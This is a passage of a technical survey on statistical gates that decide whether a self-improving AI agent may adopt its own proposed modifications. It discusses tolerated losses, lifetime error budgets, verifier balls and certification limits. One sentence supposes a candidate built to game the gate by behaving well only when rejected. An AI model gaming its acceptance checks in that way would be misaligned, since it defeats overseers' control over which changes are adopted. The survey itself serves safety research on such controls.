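The 10-point tolerance makes TRUST's betting test much easier to pass. Suppose a first-round candidate wins on 10 tasks, loses on 2 and ties on 28. With the mixture of bets that Gao and colleagues used, its e-value is about 137, enough to pass at the 1% level. Without the tolerance, the same results give an e-value of about 10. When Gao and colleagues set ε to zero on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted nothing. Its rule for earning a larger allowance couldn't help, because it applies only after a first acceptance. Until then, with equal spending, TRUST works exactly like a familywise gate that divides a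 30% budget evenly over 30 rounds.

The experiments support using a sharper test and tolerating some losses, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from limiting the share of bad updates. Measuring that would require a comparison with a familywise gate that uses the same test and tolerance, which Gao and colleagues did not run.

With more evaluation data, familywise control can work with little loss of performance. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested a gate called REUSE on a program that classifies land by forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight modifications in each of 200 rounds, and the gate reused a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted modifications were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the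 best alternative. But this problem has thousands of cheap labelled examples, while many agent developers have only a few hundred tasks, each expensive to run.

### Many tolerable losses

The more serious objection to TRUST is that the small losses it classifies as tolerable can add up. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 70% and accepts 20 updates that each lower its true score by 0.5 points. Its score falls to 60%, but the false evolution rate is zero because no single update comes close to the 10-point limit.

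Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In Schumi and Wittes's example, drug A is better than a placebo, drug B is not much worse than A, and drug C is not much worse than B. If the margins for "not much worse" are too wide, C may be worse than the placebo.

More data doesn't solve the problem. With a larger sample, a gate that requires improvement is more likely to reject a slightly worse candidate, but a noninferiority gate is more likely to accept one, because a candidate that is 0.5 points worse still meets its standard. Schumi and Wittes also warn that carelessness tends to help a new drug pass a noninferiority trial. If researchers mix up the two groups, they will probably find no difference between them and conclude that the drug is good enough.

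Easy or uninformative tasks have a similar effect in TRUST. PACE ignores ties, but TRUST counts each one as evidence against a 10-point loss. In the first round, an edit that changes nothing would reach an e-value of about 9.5 after 40 tasks and would pass after 73. With a tolerance of 15 points, 40 ties give an e-value of about 45. If we ignore the correction for reuse, that is enough to pass once two earlier acceptances have raised the level to 3%.

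This probably helps explain what happened when Gao and colleagues raised the tolerance from 10 to 15 points. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 57.68%, and the maximum drawdown rose from 0.02 to 5.33 points. The final gain barely changed.

TRUST comes with a lower bound on the expected final gain G, which shows what the guarantee leaves open:

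G ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) P − (expected tolerated losses) − (expected excess losses).

P is the expected sum of the true gains of all improving candidates that the system proposes, n is the number of tasks per round and κ is a positive constant. The last term covers losses beyond the tolerance ε, each multiplied by the error level at which the gate tests the candidate. This multiplication keeps the average effect of large losses small. For example, a candidate that would lower performance by 40 points exceeds the tolerance by 30, and at a 1% error level this excess subtracts only 0.3 points from the bound.

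The middle term adds up the losses of accepted updates, each capped at ε, and it need not shrink as n grows. In the example of 20 small losses, it subtracts the full 10 points. The bound rules out a large expected loss from unacceptable updates, but not slow decline. It also applies only to large samples. With the bets used in the experiments, the proof requires thousands of tasks per round, but the experiments used 40. The limit on the false evolution rate doesn't depend on sample size.

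### Approval policies for medical software

Bio-creep was a concern for machine-learning systems before language-model agents began editing themselves. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied how a regulator could let a manufacturer update diagnostic software automatically in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021). They call an update acceptable if it is better than a reference version on at least one measure and not worse by more than a set margin on any other. Their simulations used two measures, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 points.

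The Reset policy compares each update with the version now in use, as TRUST does. In one simulation, nothing about the patients or the data changed over time. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Reset approved about nine updates in an average run, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to about 72%.

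Comparing every update with the original version, which Feng and colleagues call the Baseline policy, prevented most of the decline in that simulation. But once the software has improved, an update can undo most of the progress and still compare well with the original. When proposals alternately improved and deteriorated, Baseline ended at about 75% on both measures, while Reset ended at 80%.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines the two comparisons. An update must clearly improve on the incumbent in at least one main objective and must not be much worse than a fixed reference version on any protected capability. Replacing the reference version requires a separate test, to keep the total decline bounded. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent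 Fallback* (2026) suggests setting a budget for the total tolerated loss instead.

Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each update with every version approved so far. Their BAC policy, named after the "bad approval count", limits the expected number of approvals that fail this standard within a moving window of time. Their BABR policy limits a ratio of bad approvals, much as TRUST does, but its denominator counts only benchmarks, which are approved versions that have also proved better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues rejected a count of all approvals because a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other. TRUST counts all approvals, so harmless edits that achieve nothing still raise its error level for later candidates.

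BAC and BABR kept sensitivity and specificity at about 78% in the simulation where Reset fell to 72%. But they slowed progress when every proposal really improved both measures by 4 points. Average sensitivity over that run was 75.3% under BAC and 75.7% under BABR, compared with 77.1% under Reset.

Feng and colleagues describe the error allowance as wealth that a policy spends whenever it starts a set of tests. BAC gets the wealth back when those tests leave the window, and BABR also earns more with each new benchmark. When improvements came slowly, BABR often found at most one benchmark within a window, so it had little chance to earn more. If the window covers the software's whole lifetime, BAC never recovers the allowance it spends, and its ability to approve good updates declines as the allowance runs down, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that their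 policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

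## The case that a fixed lifetime risk brings improvement to a halt

Alpha-death, the problem that Feng and colleagues encountered, threatens every gate with a fixed lifetime budget, because the error levels of its tests can't add up to more than the budget. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes how the levels shrink towards zero until the gate rejects nearly everything.

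Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that the problem has no solution for most gates. A limit on total risk also limits how many good changes the gate will ever accept, so a system with a lifetime guarantee must eventually stop improving. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the evidence about each candidate never gets better than some fixed quality.

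### Why fewer bad changes means fewer good ones

Suppose a system goes on proposing changes for ever. Let f_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th proposal if it is bad, and t_n the probability that the gate accepts it if it is good. Scrivens wants a gate for which

f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + … < ∞ and t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + … = ∞.

If the total for f is finite, there is a positive chance that the gate never accepts a bad change. The total for t is the expected number of acceptances if every proposal is good, so an infinite total means that the gate never effectively shuts down. Scrivens calls a change good if it keeps the system safe, but the same mathematics applies if "good" means better than the incumbent.

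The difficulty is that good and bad changes can produce the same evidence. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is when the change is good than when it is bad. If the gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set A, its chance of accepting a good change is

t = ∫_A L dP_bad,

where P_bad is the distribution of evidence from bad changes. Hölder's inequality splits this integral into two factors. For any r > 1,

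t ≤ (∫ L^r dP_bad)^(1/r) × P_bad(A)^(1 − 1/r) = C f^s, where s = 1 − 1/r.

The constant C depends on how well the evidence separates good changes from bad ones, not on how the gate uses it. The bound therefore applies to every accept-or-reject rule, including rules that learn from experience and committees of several rules.

Suppose the evidence is a single normally distributed score, and good changes score one standard deviation higher on average than bad ones. Taking r = 3 gives C ≈ 2.72 and s = 2/3. If the gate may accept only one bad change in 1,000, the bound on t is 2.7%, and the best possible test accepts 1.8% of good changes.

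Now let the permitted risk shrink as a power of n, so that f_n = c/n^p with p > 1. The bound becomes

t_n ≤ C c^s / n^(ps),

and the sum over all n is finite if ps > 1. Since s can be as close to 1 as we like, some choice of r always achieves this, provided that C is finite for that r. The gate can then expect to accept only a finite number of good changes, however long it runs.

SGM's schedule, α_k = δ/[k(k+1)], shrinks like a power law with p = 2. With δ = 0.05 and evidence as weak as in the example, the bound limits the expected number of acceptances in an endless run to about 1.3, even if every proposal is good.

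### The exception for slow schedules

Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, had already found this effect in ordinary hypothesis testing. They proved that, for a stream of normally distributed test results, a power-law schedule yields a finite expected number of true discoveries, and that this number rises when the schedule shrinks more slowly. They recommend schedules that shrink more slowly than any of these power laws, such as one proportional to 1/(n ln² n).

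Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility proof fails for such schedules. The sum of 1/(n ln² n) is finite but becomes infinite when each term is raised to a power s below 1, so Hölder's inequality no longer gives a finite bound on the sum of t_n. In the example with normal scores, the sum of t_n is infinite because the best test accepts good changes roughly e^√(2 ln n) times as often as bad ones. This factor eventually outgrows ln² n, and t_n then exceeds 1/n, whose sum is infinite.

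This can happen even if the improvements slowly get harder to detect. *Interactive Martingale Tests for the Global Null* (2019) shows that a schedule of this form is certain to produce a detection eventually if the effects shrink towards zero slowly enough. The exception is relevant to existing systems because Sengupta's SEA uses exactly this kind of schedule.

### The ceiling for a finite run

An infinite total can still grow too slowly to be useful, so Scrivens also calculates the most that any gate can achieve in N proposals. If the f_n add up to B, the best strategy is to give every proposal the same risk, B/N, because each extra bit of risk buys fewer good acceptances than the last. With the same normal scores, the ceiling is

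U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + 1),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With B = 1 and N = 100, each bad change may pass with probability 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, adding 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.092, so the ceiling is about 9 accepted improvements. With the same B, the ceiling is about 33 for 10,000 proposals and 87 for a million. Increasing the number of proposals from 100 to a million therefore raises the ceiling less than tenfold.

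These figures assume that every proposal is good, while B = 1 means one expected false acceptance if every proposal is bad. If half are good, the figures and the expected false acceptances both halve. B = 1 is also lenient: with the 5% that SGM allows, the ceiling for a million proposals falls from 87 to below 8.

The ceiling covers every schedule, including slow ones, so it is more practical than the theorem about endless runs. But it still depends on scores that differ by only one standard deviation.

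Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 gates on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Most of the gates were classifiers that predicted whether the robot would hit something from the network's parameters or summary statistics of them. All 18 failed to meet the two conditions, and one accepted nothing after step 42.

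This is weak support for the theorem. Most of the classifiers failed because they kept accepting bad changes at a roughly constant rate, and any constant rate adds up to an infinite total. A gate with a lifetime budget would instead become stricter over time.

The same work also tested two gates based on methods from safe reinforcement learning. When the gates could run only short simulations of each change, they made 17 and 54 false acceptances in 200 steps. With the full simulation they made none, and they still accepted 37 and 78 safe changes. Scrivens thinks full simulation takes too much computation to count as a solution, but the result shows that better evidence can remove the conflict between the two conditions.

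### A verifier instead of a test

Scrivens's own solution is to prove that a change is safe. Start with a network that keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Suppose that moving the network's parameters by a distance d can shift the robot's path by at most L × d, where L is now a number called the Lipschitz constant. Any network within a distance

r = m/L

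of the original then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles. The verifier accepts a change only if it stays inside this ball. If L is correct, the verifier never accepts an unsafe network for those scenarios. It therefore uses up no error budget, and the number of safe changes it accepts can grow in proportion to the number of proposals.

On the small robot controller, the verifier accepted all 500 changes, and none were unsafe. However, these random changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones in the classifier tests. At the original size, the verifier would accept fewer than one change in a million. A gate that accepted everything would also have made no mistakes on the smaller changes, since all of them stayed inside the ball.

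To get further, the system can move to a better network inside the ball, check that it is safe and draw a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm, reward improved steadily over ten such balls, with no false acceptance in any of five runs. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run, and the balls shrank with it. One of the five runs also accepted six unsafe changes, which was possible only because the Lipschitz constant was an estimate. A verifier with a correct constant can't accept an unsafe change.

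The same weakness affects the test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens fine-tuned 147,456 added weights and reached a perplexity of 16.3 on held-out text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A change counted as safe if perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice that value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the estimated chance of accepting a safe change was 35.2%.

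Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from 100 random probes and multiplied it by five for safety, which gave 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The 50 successes therefore give little evidence about whether the formula's own radius is safe. Eight of 100 changes outside the capped ball were unsafe, and all eight were more than 1.5 times the capped radius from its center. If any of them were within 97 of the center, the estimated constant was too low.

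In a larger experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, the results depended heavily on the safety check at the centre of each ball. With a check of 10 adversarial prompts, 200 fine-tuning steps produced no detected failures. With 50 prompts, 151 steps fell within the ball and were accepted without the full check, and 20 of the other 49 failed the full check. The final model also failed the full check.

Even a perfect version of this verifier would certify safety, not improvement. In the GPT-2 test, a change that doubled the perplexity to just under 32.6 would count as safe. Replacing "safe" with "better than the incumbent" doesn't work, because the incumbent is at the centre of the ball and isn't better than itself, so there is no margin from which to calculate a radius. In the robot experiments, the improvement came from measuring each candidate's score separately.

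The verifier also needs a meaningful distance between versions. Scrivens assumes continuous changes to a network's parameters and warns that the results may not apply to discrete changes. Hölder's inequality still applies to the test results of edited harnesses, provided that good and bad edits can produce the same results. But there is no obvious distance between two prompts or programs that limits how differently an agent will behave. So for most systems in this field, the choice is still between better and worse statistical tests.

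### How quickly tests lose power

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower version of the stalling result in the revised SGM paper. Their Proposition 1 assumes that no test result is more than C times as probable for the actual candidate as for a useless one, with the same C at every attempt. A useless candidate passes attempt k with probability at most α_k, so the actual candidate passes with probability at most C α_k. Adding this up over all attempts gives

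expected acceptances ≤ C (α_1 + α_2 + …) ≤ Cδ.

Since the expected number of acceptances is finite, the probability that the gate accepts infinitely many changes is zero. This result corresponds to Scrivens's bound with s = 1 and holds even for slow schedules. It does not apply to normal scores, because their likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

Wu and colleagues don't conclude that every system with a lifetime guarantee must stall. They point out that declining power alone doesn't prove a stall. If the chance of acceptance fell as 1/k, it would approach zero, but the expected number of acceptances would still be infinite.

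The size of C shows how little the proposition predicts in practice. Suppose each candidate gets 512 observations, each of them +1 or −1, and the true gain is 10 points. A +1 then has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for a useless candidate, so it is 1.1 times as probable. The most favourable possible result is 512 straight wins, which gives

C = 1.1⁵¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹.

With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁹ accepted changes. A system that accepted one every second would take more than two trillion years to reach it. Wu and colleagues give only the general bound for any gain, 2⁵¹², and say it is far too large to predict when a system will stop. The figure for a 10-point gain isn't in their paper, but it supports the same conclusion.

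But power can fall to a useless level much sooner. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that a candidate with a 10-point gain passes confirmation in this setting. Their test stakes 20% of its wealth on each observation and checks the result after 32, 128 and 512 observations. The last column gives the highest power any test could have at the same error level with at most 512 observations.

| Error level | Power of the test used | Best possible power |
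|---|---|---|
| 5%, without a lifetime budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Attempt 1 (2.5%) | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Attempt 2 (0.83%) | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Attempt 10 (0.045%) | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Attempt 40 (0.003%) | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the tenth attempt, the gate misses more than 95% of the candidates that would bring a 10-point gain. Part of the problem is the test itself, because a stake of 20% makes wealth grow on average only if the gain is slightly above 10 points. A mixture of six stakes had even lower power, at 1.7%. But a better test couldn't raise the power above 14.6%.

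The observations in this calculation are also unusually noisy, because the two systems never tie. If the incumbent and the candidate agreed on most tasks, the same number of observations would give a clearer result. Even so, a lifetime budget becomes a serious obstacle if each candidate is tested on only a few hundred tasks.

Knowing the number of attempts in advance helps a little. A system that will make at most 40 attempts can divide its 5% lifetime risk equally, giving each a level of 0.125%. That level is higher than the open-ended schedule allows from the sixth attempt on. Restarting the budget from time to time would help more, but the guarantee would no longer cover the system's whole life.

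### What changes if the evidence grows

Both stalling results hold the quality of the evidence fixed. Scrivens lets the distributions of good and bad evidence change over time, but the same limit on their separation must apply at every step. Wu and colleagues need the same C for every attempt, and they note that their result may not apply to a system whose evidence grows. They and Scrivens don't calculate how much growth is enough, but the sample-size formula for the Hoeffding gate gives an answer.

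For a constant gain and power, the number of observations in that formula grows no faster than in proportion to ln(1/α_k). Under SGM's schedule,

ln(1/α_k) = ln(1/δ) + ln k + ln(k+1),

which is close to 2 ln k when k is large. So the required number of observations grows only with the logarithm of the attempt number.

For a 10-point gain and 80% power, the formula gives about 2,030 observations at the first attempt, 3,270 at the tenth, 4,540 at the hundredth and 5,760 at the thousandth. The millionth attempt needs about 9,260, less than five times as many as the first. Throughout the run, a gate that follows this plan accepts at least 80% of the 10-point improvements it tests, while its lifetime risk of a false acceptance stays below 5%. It therefore meets both of Scrivens's conditions for gains of this size, even with a power-law schedule.

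This doesn't contradict either theorem. With n observations, Wu and colleagues' C for a 10-point gain is 1.1ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. In Scrivens's example, more data moves the scores of good and bad changes further apart.

Testing on more tasks greatly raises the finite-run ceiling. Suppose a good change brings a 5-point gain, and the incumbent and candidate disagree on a quarter of the tasks. The measured gain on 100 tasks then has a standard error of about 5 points, so good changes score on average one standard deviation higher than useless ones, as in Scrivens's calculation. With 400 tasks the difference is two standard deviations, and the ceiling for a million proposals rises from 87 to about 2,950. With about 2,260 tasks the ceiling reaches 500,000, the number Scrivens gives for the verifier. The gap between Scrivens's test, which accepts 87 changes, and the verifier,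 which accepts 500,000, is therefore mostly due to a difference in the strength of the evidence.

A thousand attempts under the growing plan would take about 5.2 million paired comparisons, 2.6 times the 2.0 million needed if each attempt used as many as the first. That increase may be acceptable for a developer with cheap automatic grading. But a developer who can't collect even the 2,030 comparisons for the first attempt already has too little data, and the lifetime budget makes the shortage worse.

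A system can't keep improving by equal amounts forever, because reward can't exceed 1, as Cai and colleagues point out. A system that scores 50% can make at most five improvements of 10 points, even with a perfect gate and no limit on risk. Scrivens's requirement that accepted good changes go on forever makes sense for safety, since a system can make any number of safe changes, but it can hold for improvement only if the gains eventually keep shrinking.

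The early part of a run therefore matters more than its infinite future. Under a fixed lifetime risk, a system with five large improvements left to find can still stall before finding them if it wastes its first attempts on useless candidates and never collects more data. If it does collect more, a stricter error level increases the required sample only modestly, because the increase is logarithmic. Detecting smaller gains increases the sample much faster, because halving the gain quadruples the sample needed.

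## The case that finding good changes and confirming them are separate limits

More evaluation data can keep a gate from losing power, but a gate can only accept modifications that the system generates. The stalling results of Scrivens and of Wu and colleagues don't address where good candidates come from. Cai and colleagues treat generation as a separate limit with its own probability.

They start from the worry that an agent that edits its harness in response to failures may repair some tasks and break others that used to work. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) documents a similar problem when someone else changes an agent's harness. It reports adaptation gains of up to 110.2% but forgetting of up to 34.7%, and recommends measuring adaptation and retention separately.

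### Splitting the gain

Let a(t) be the candidate's average reward on task t minus the incumbent's, and let ψ(t) be the probability that the incumbent fails the task. The incumbent's failure rate, Z, is the average of ψ(t) over the task distribution. Since ψ(t) and 1 − ψ(t) add up to 1, the true gain splits exactly into two parts:

J(candidate) − J(incumbent) = E[ψ(t) a(t)] + E[(1 − ψ(t)) a(t)].

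The first part, L, comes from failed tasks, and the second comes from retained tasks. Each task is split between the two parts according to how often the incumbent fails or solves it, so a task it solves on 70% of its runs counts 30% towards the first part and 70% towards the second.

The second part equals 1 − Z times the average change on retained tasks. If D is the mean absolute change on those tasks, the average change can't be lower than −D, so

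gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 equally likely tasks, always the same ones. A modification repairs 8 of them but breaks 3 of the other 70. Then Z = 0.3, L = 8/100 and D = 3/70, and the bound is

0.08 − 0.7 × 3/70 = 0.05,

or 5 points. Here the bound is exact, because an agent that always passes a task can only get worse at it.

The bound is much looser when results vary from run to run. If an agent solves every task half the time and a modification raises this to 90%, the true gain is 40 points, but only 20 count towards L. The other 20 fall on retained tasks, where D counts them as a possible loss, so the bound is zero. Cai and colleagues also have a rule that counts only decreases as losses, which would give this modification 20 points.

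Comparing overall scores would also detect the 5-point gain in the first example, without the split. The split matters when an edit repairs 25 tasks and breaks 20. The overall gain is again 5 points, but D is 0.29 instead of 0.04, and people who relied on those 20 tasks would be worse off.

A limit on D protects retained tasks only on average. With a limit of 0.05, a type of task that makes up 5% of the retained tasks could fail completely. To protect every group of at least that size, Cai and colleagues suggest limiting the average change on the worst-affected 5%, which can take up to about 20 times as much data.

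### Qualified modifications and reachability

A modification is qualified if L is at least λ and D is at most δ, where the developer chooses both limits in advance. To guarantee a gain of γ, the developer can set

λ = γ + (1 − Z)δ.

With Z = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and a desired gain of 2 points, λ is 0.055. The modification that repairs 8 tasks and breaks 3 is qualified, but one that repairs 3 and breaks none is not, although it improves the agent by 3 points. A system can therefore run out of qualified modifications while smaller improvements remain.

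Qualification depends on the true averages, so a better or worse test doesn't change it. The test doesn't change reachability either, which is the probability that one run of the generation process yields a qualified modification. A run includes everything the agent does before it submits an edit, such as testing and repairing a draft. Runs that produce no valid edit count as failures. Reachability can change from one step to the next because it also depends on the agent's history and context, such as which failures it sees.

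### The Two-Gate rule

Cai and colleagues' test for a single candidate uses three sets of data. The agent writes the modification from one batch of failed tasks. The test then measures how much the modification repairs on a second, separate batch of failed tasks. The third set is a stored sample of tasks the incumbent has handled, each labeled with whether the incumbent failed.

From these data the procedure calculates three estimates:

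- Ẑ is the share of stored records with a failure label.
- L̂ is Ẑ times the candidate's average lead over the incumbent on the second batch of failed tasks.
- D̂ is the average absolute difference between the two versions on the stored tasks that the incumbent did not fail.

The procedure reruns both versions on every task to compute L̂ and D̂. If it reused the incumbent's old results, even a useless edit would appear to fix some of the failed tasks, because some of those failures were bad luck and wouldn't happen again.

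The error margins combine four sources of error. Let ε_V be the error in one version's average reward on a single task, and ε_Z the error in the failure rate. ε_F and ε_R are the errors from having drawn these particular failed and retained tasks. Then the margins for L̂ and D̂ are

ε_L = ε_Z + (Ẑ + ε_Z)(2ε_V + ε_F)

ε_D = (2ε_V + ε_R + ε_Z)/(1 − Ẑ).

The rule accepts the candidate if L̂ ≥ τ, D̂ ≤ δ and

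Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

The first two conditions are the gates that give the rule its name. The third checks that the guaranteed gain is positive even when every error is unfavorable. This check uses the thresholds τ and δ rather than the candidate's own results, so a candidate that breaks nothing gets the same Δ as one that breaks as much as the rule allows.

The procedure abstains and keeps the incumbent if too few failures turn up within a preset number of tasks, if the agent returns no valid edit, or if there is no usable stored sample. Each acceptance also makes the stored sample unusable for the next step, because its labels describe the old incumbent's failures and the sample has already influenced the choice of the new incumbent.

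The probability of accepting a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is guaranteed to be at most β, the total probability that any error margin fails. This probability is per attempt, including attempts that end in abstention, not per accepted candidate. If β is 5% and the procedure accepts a candidate in 10% of its attempts, up to half of the accepted candidates could have a gain below Δ. If the β values for a whole run add up to a small total, the guaranteed gains also add up.

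The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the task distribution does not depend on which version of the agent is in use. The second assumption would fail if people gave a better agent harder tasks. The evaluation tasks must also be representative of that distribution, and any dependence among the tasks must be weak enough for the error margins to hold.

All of this concerns the measured reward. If that reward can differ from what the designer wants by up to 2 points on any output, a certified gain of 5 points guarantees a real gain of only 1 point, because the measured reward may be 2 points too high for the candidate and 2 points too low for the incumbent.

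### What the rule costs

The earlier modification repairs 8 tasks and breaks 3, with τ = 0.08, δ = 0.05 and Ẑ = 0.3. If each of the four errors is 1 point, Δ is −1.5 points and the rule must reject the modification. If each is half a point, Δ is 1.5 points and the rule can accept it.

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the failure rate alone to within half a point with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 task records, whereas the direct comparison of overall scores described earlier takes about 7,200 tasks to confirm the same 5-point gain with 80% power.

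Having too few rollouts per task also inflates D̂, because D̂ is an average of absolute values. Suppose both versions solve a task half the time. With one rollout of each version, they will disagree half the time, so the apparent change on such tasks averages 50 points even though nothing has changed. Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce this bias. More rollouts per task reduce it, but slowly. With 100 rollouts of each version, the apparent change is still about 5.6 points, which is more than the example allows.

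In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues calculate how many rollouts are needed when the observed failure rate is 30% and the error level for each task is strict. Keeping the combined rollout error of the two versions being compared below a third of the failure rate takes about 2,800 rollouts per version on every task. A sharper bound for paired results reduces this to 833 if the differences between the two vary little. With 50 rollouts, neither bound is tight enough to certify an improvement.

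Two-Gate is hard to use in practice for agents whose results vary between runs. It is more useful for seeing which quantities this kind of guarantee has to control. A fully deterministic agent needs only one rollout per task, which removes the rollout error, but it must still be tested on many tasks.

### Where a good change can get lost

When the agent generates a pool of candidates, progress can fail at generation, certification or selection. The pool may contain no qualified modification, the gate may not certify a qualified one, or the selector (the rule that picks which candidate to adopt) may not pick a qualified one that the gate has certified.

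For pools, Cai and colleagues use a certifier that calculates confidence intervals for each candidate's L and D. It certifies a candidate if the whole interval for L is at or above λ and the whole interval for D is at or below δ.

If P is reachability and Q is the expected share of all generated outputs that are both qualified and certified, then P − Q measures the loss at certification. For example, if 40% of outputs are qualified but only 10% are both qualified and certified, certification loses three quarters of the qualified modifications.

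Selection applies to the pool as a whole. Let H be the probability that the pool contains at least one modification that is both qualified and certified, and R the probability that the system adopts such a modification. The loss at selection is H − R. If the selector must choose a certified candidate whenever there is one, this loss occurs only when the gate has also certified an unqualified candidate. A selector that picks the candidate with the highest development score could lose much more.

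SGM selects on development scores before it certifies anything, so a good modification with an unlucky score may never reach the test.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) also separates searching for changes from deciding whether to accept them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in its most general setting, no program that always reaches a decision can accept only improvements and never miss one. It proves this both for judging a given candidate and for searching through proposals.

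The difficulty arises because a candidate's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision. For instance, a candidate could contain a copy of the gate and perform well only if the gate rejects it. The difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data, and it also applies to randomised gates with bounded error. It disappears when evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite and known, because a program can then check every proposal. Real agents work within such limits, so the shortage of evaluation data is usually the more practical concern.

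### Why rejections don't reveal the cause

Two systems can each get 2% of their candidates certified for different reasons. In one, 2% of candidates are qualified and the gate certifies all of them. In the other, 40% are qualified and the gate certifies one in twenty of those. Neither gate accepts an unqualified candidate, and their acceptance records look the same. To get more candidates certified, the first system needs a better way to generate candidates and the second needs a better test.

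A bound that appears in both versions of Cai and colleagues' paper shows how little a low rate reveals. Let ρ be the probability that a generated candidate is certified, and let β now be the probability that its intervals miss the true values. Then

P⁺ − β ≤ ρ ≤ P + β.

P⁺ is the probability of generating a modification that meets each requirement with a margin of at least the maximum interval width. Such a modification has L ≥ λ + w_L and D ≤ δ − w_D, where w_L and w_D are the maximum widths of the intervals for L and D.

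The proof starts with the case in which the intervals contain the true values. Every certified candidate is then qualified, which gives the upper limit on ρ. Every candidate counted in P⁺ also passes, because it meets the requirements even at the unfavourable ends of its intervals, and this gives the lower limit. The β terms allow for the cases in which the intervals miss the true values.

With ρ = 2% and β = 1%, reachability is at least 1% and P⁺ is at most 3%. Modifications far above the requirements are therefore rare, but the bound sets no useful upper limit on reachability. In the running example, λ is 5.5 points and δ is 5. If the interval for L is up to 4 points wide and the one for D up to 2, only modifications with L of at least 9.5 points and D of at most 3 are sure to pass when the intervals are correct. The modification that repairs 8 tasks and breaks 3 is qualified but could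 easily fail. If the interval for D can be more than 5 points wide, no modification is sure to pass, and a low certification rate is compatible with any reachability above 1%.

A high rate is more informative. If the gate certifies 40% of candidates and β is 1%, at least 39% of candidates are qualified.

Two cases described earlier show the difference. Sengupta's harness gate had enough tasks to confirm only a very large gain, so its rejections are weak evidence that the edits were bad. SGM had enough data on its second image classifier, and the audit found almost no gain, so the problem there was the candidate.

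An audit can also estimate reachability directly. The developer draws new modifications from the same generation process and tests them thoroughly on tasks not used to generate or certify them. Some will have intervals that clearly meet the requirements, some will clearly fail, and the rest will remain unresolved. Apart from sampling error, reachability lies between the share that clearly qualifies and the combined share that qualifies or is unresolved. Drawing more modifications reduces the sampling error, but resolving the unclear cases requires more evaluation.

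### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the audit shows that qualified modifications are rare, the agent needs a better way of generating them, such as more informative failure reports, a stronger model or a different search procedure. More test data doesn't change which modifications are qualified. Generating more candidates can help if reachability is above zero, but each candidate then gets a smaller share of a fixed evaluation budget.

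Some targets are impossible because L can't exceed the failure rate. For example, an agent that fails 4% of its tasks can never produce a modification with L of 5.5 points. The developer then has to accept smaller gains or a tighter limit on retained-task changes, which lowers the λ needed for the same guaranteed gain.

If qualified modifications are common but the gate rarely certifies them, the developer should collect more evaluation tasks or rollouts, or use a test with more statistical power. It also helps if the gate counts only drops in performance on retained tasks, so that it doesn't penalise a candidate for improving on them. In Cai and colleagues' experiment on DS-1000, a set of Python programming problems, many candidates the gate rejected appeared qualified in a later audit.

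Better search alone does not change what a verifier can accept. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) tested this with an agent that repairs Boolean programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, counterexample feedback reduced verifier calls but didn't increase the range of tasks with acceptable solutions. Changing the agent's permissions did add a new target, and a proof showed that no program available under the old permissions could meet it. Lu's separation of the two limits doesn't depend on noisy scores, whereas with a statistical gate, more data can also allow more modifications to be certified.

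A loss at selection is usually the easiest to fix because doing so requires no new modifications or test data. The selector should choose only among certified candidates, and it can rank them by the lower limit on their overall gain instead of by their raw scores.

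## Does a better score make good modifications harder to generate?

No agent can score above 100%, so one that solves 95% of its tasks has less room to improve than one that solves 50%. Below that limit, though, the score doesn't determine reachability (the chance of generating a qualified modification), so good modifications aren't necessarily rarer for the higher-scoring agent.

### What the score scale rules out

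No modification can raise a score of J by more than 1 − J. Once J is above 1 − λ, a developer who requires a gain of λ can't get it, regardless of which model writes the modifications or how many times it tries. For example, a system that scores 92% can't gain 10 points.

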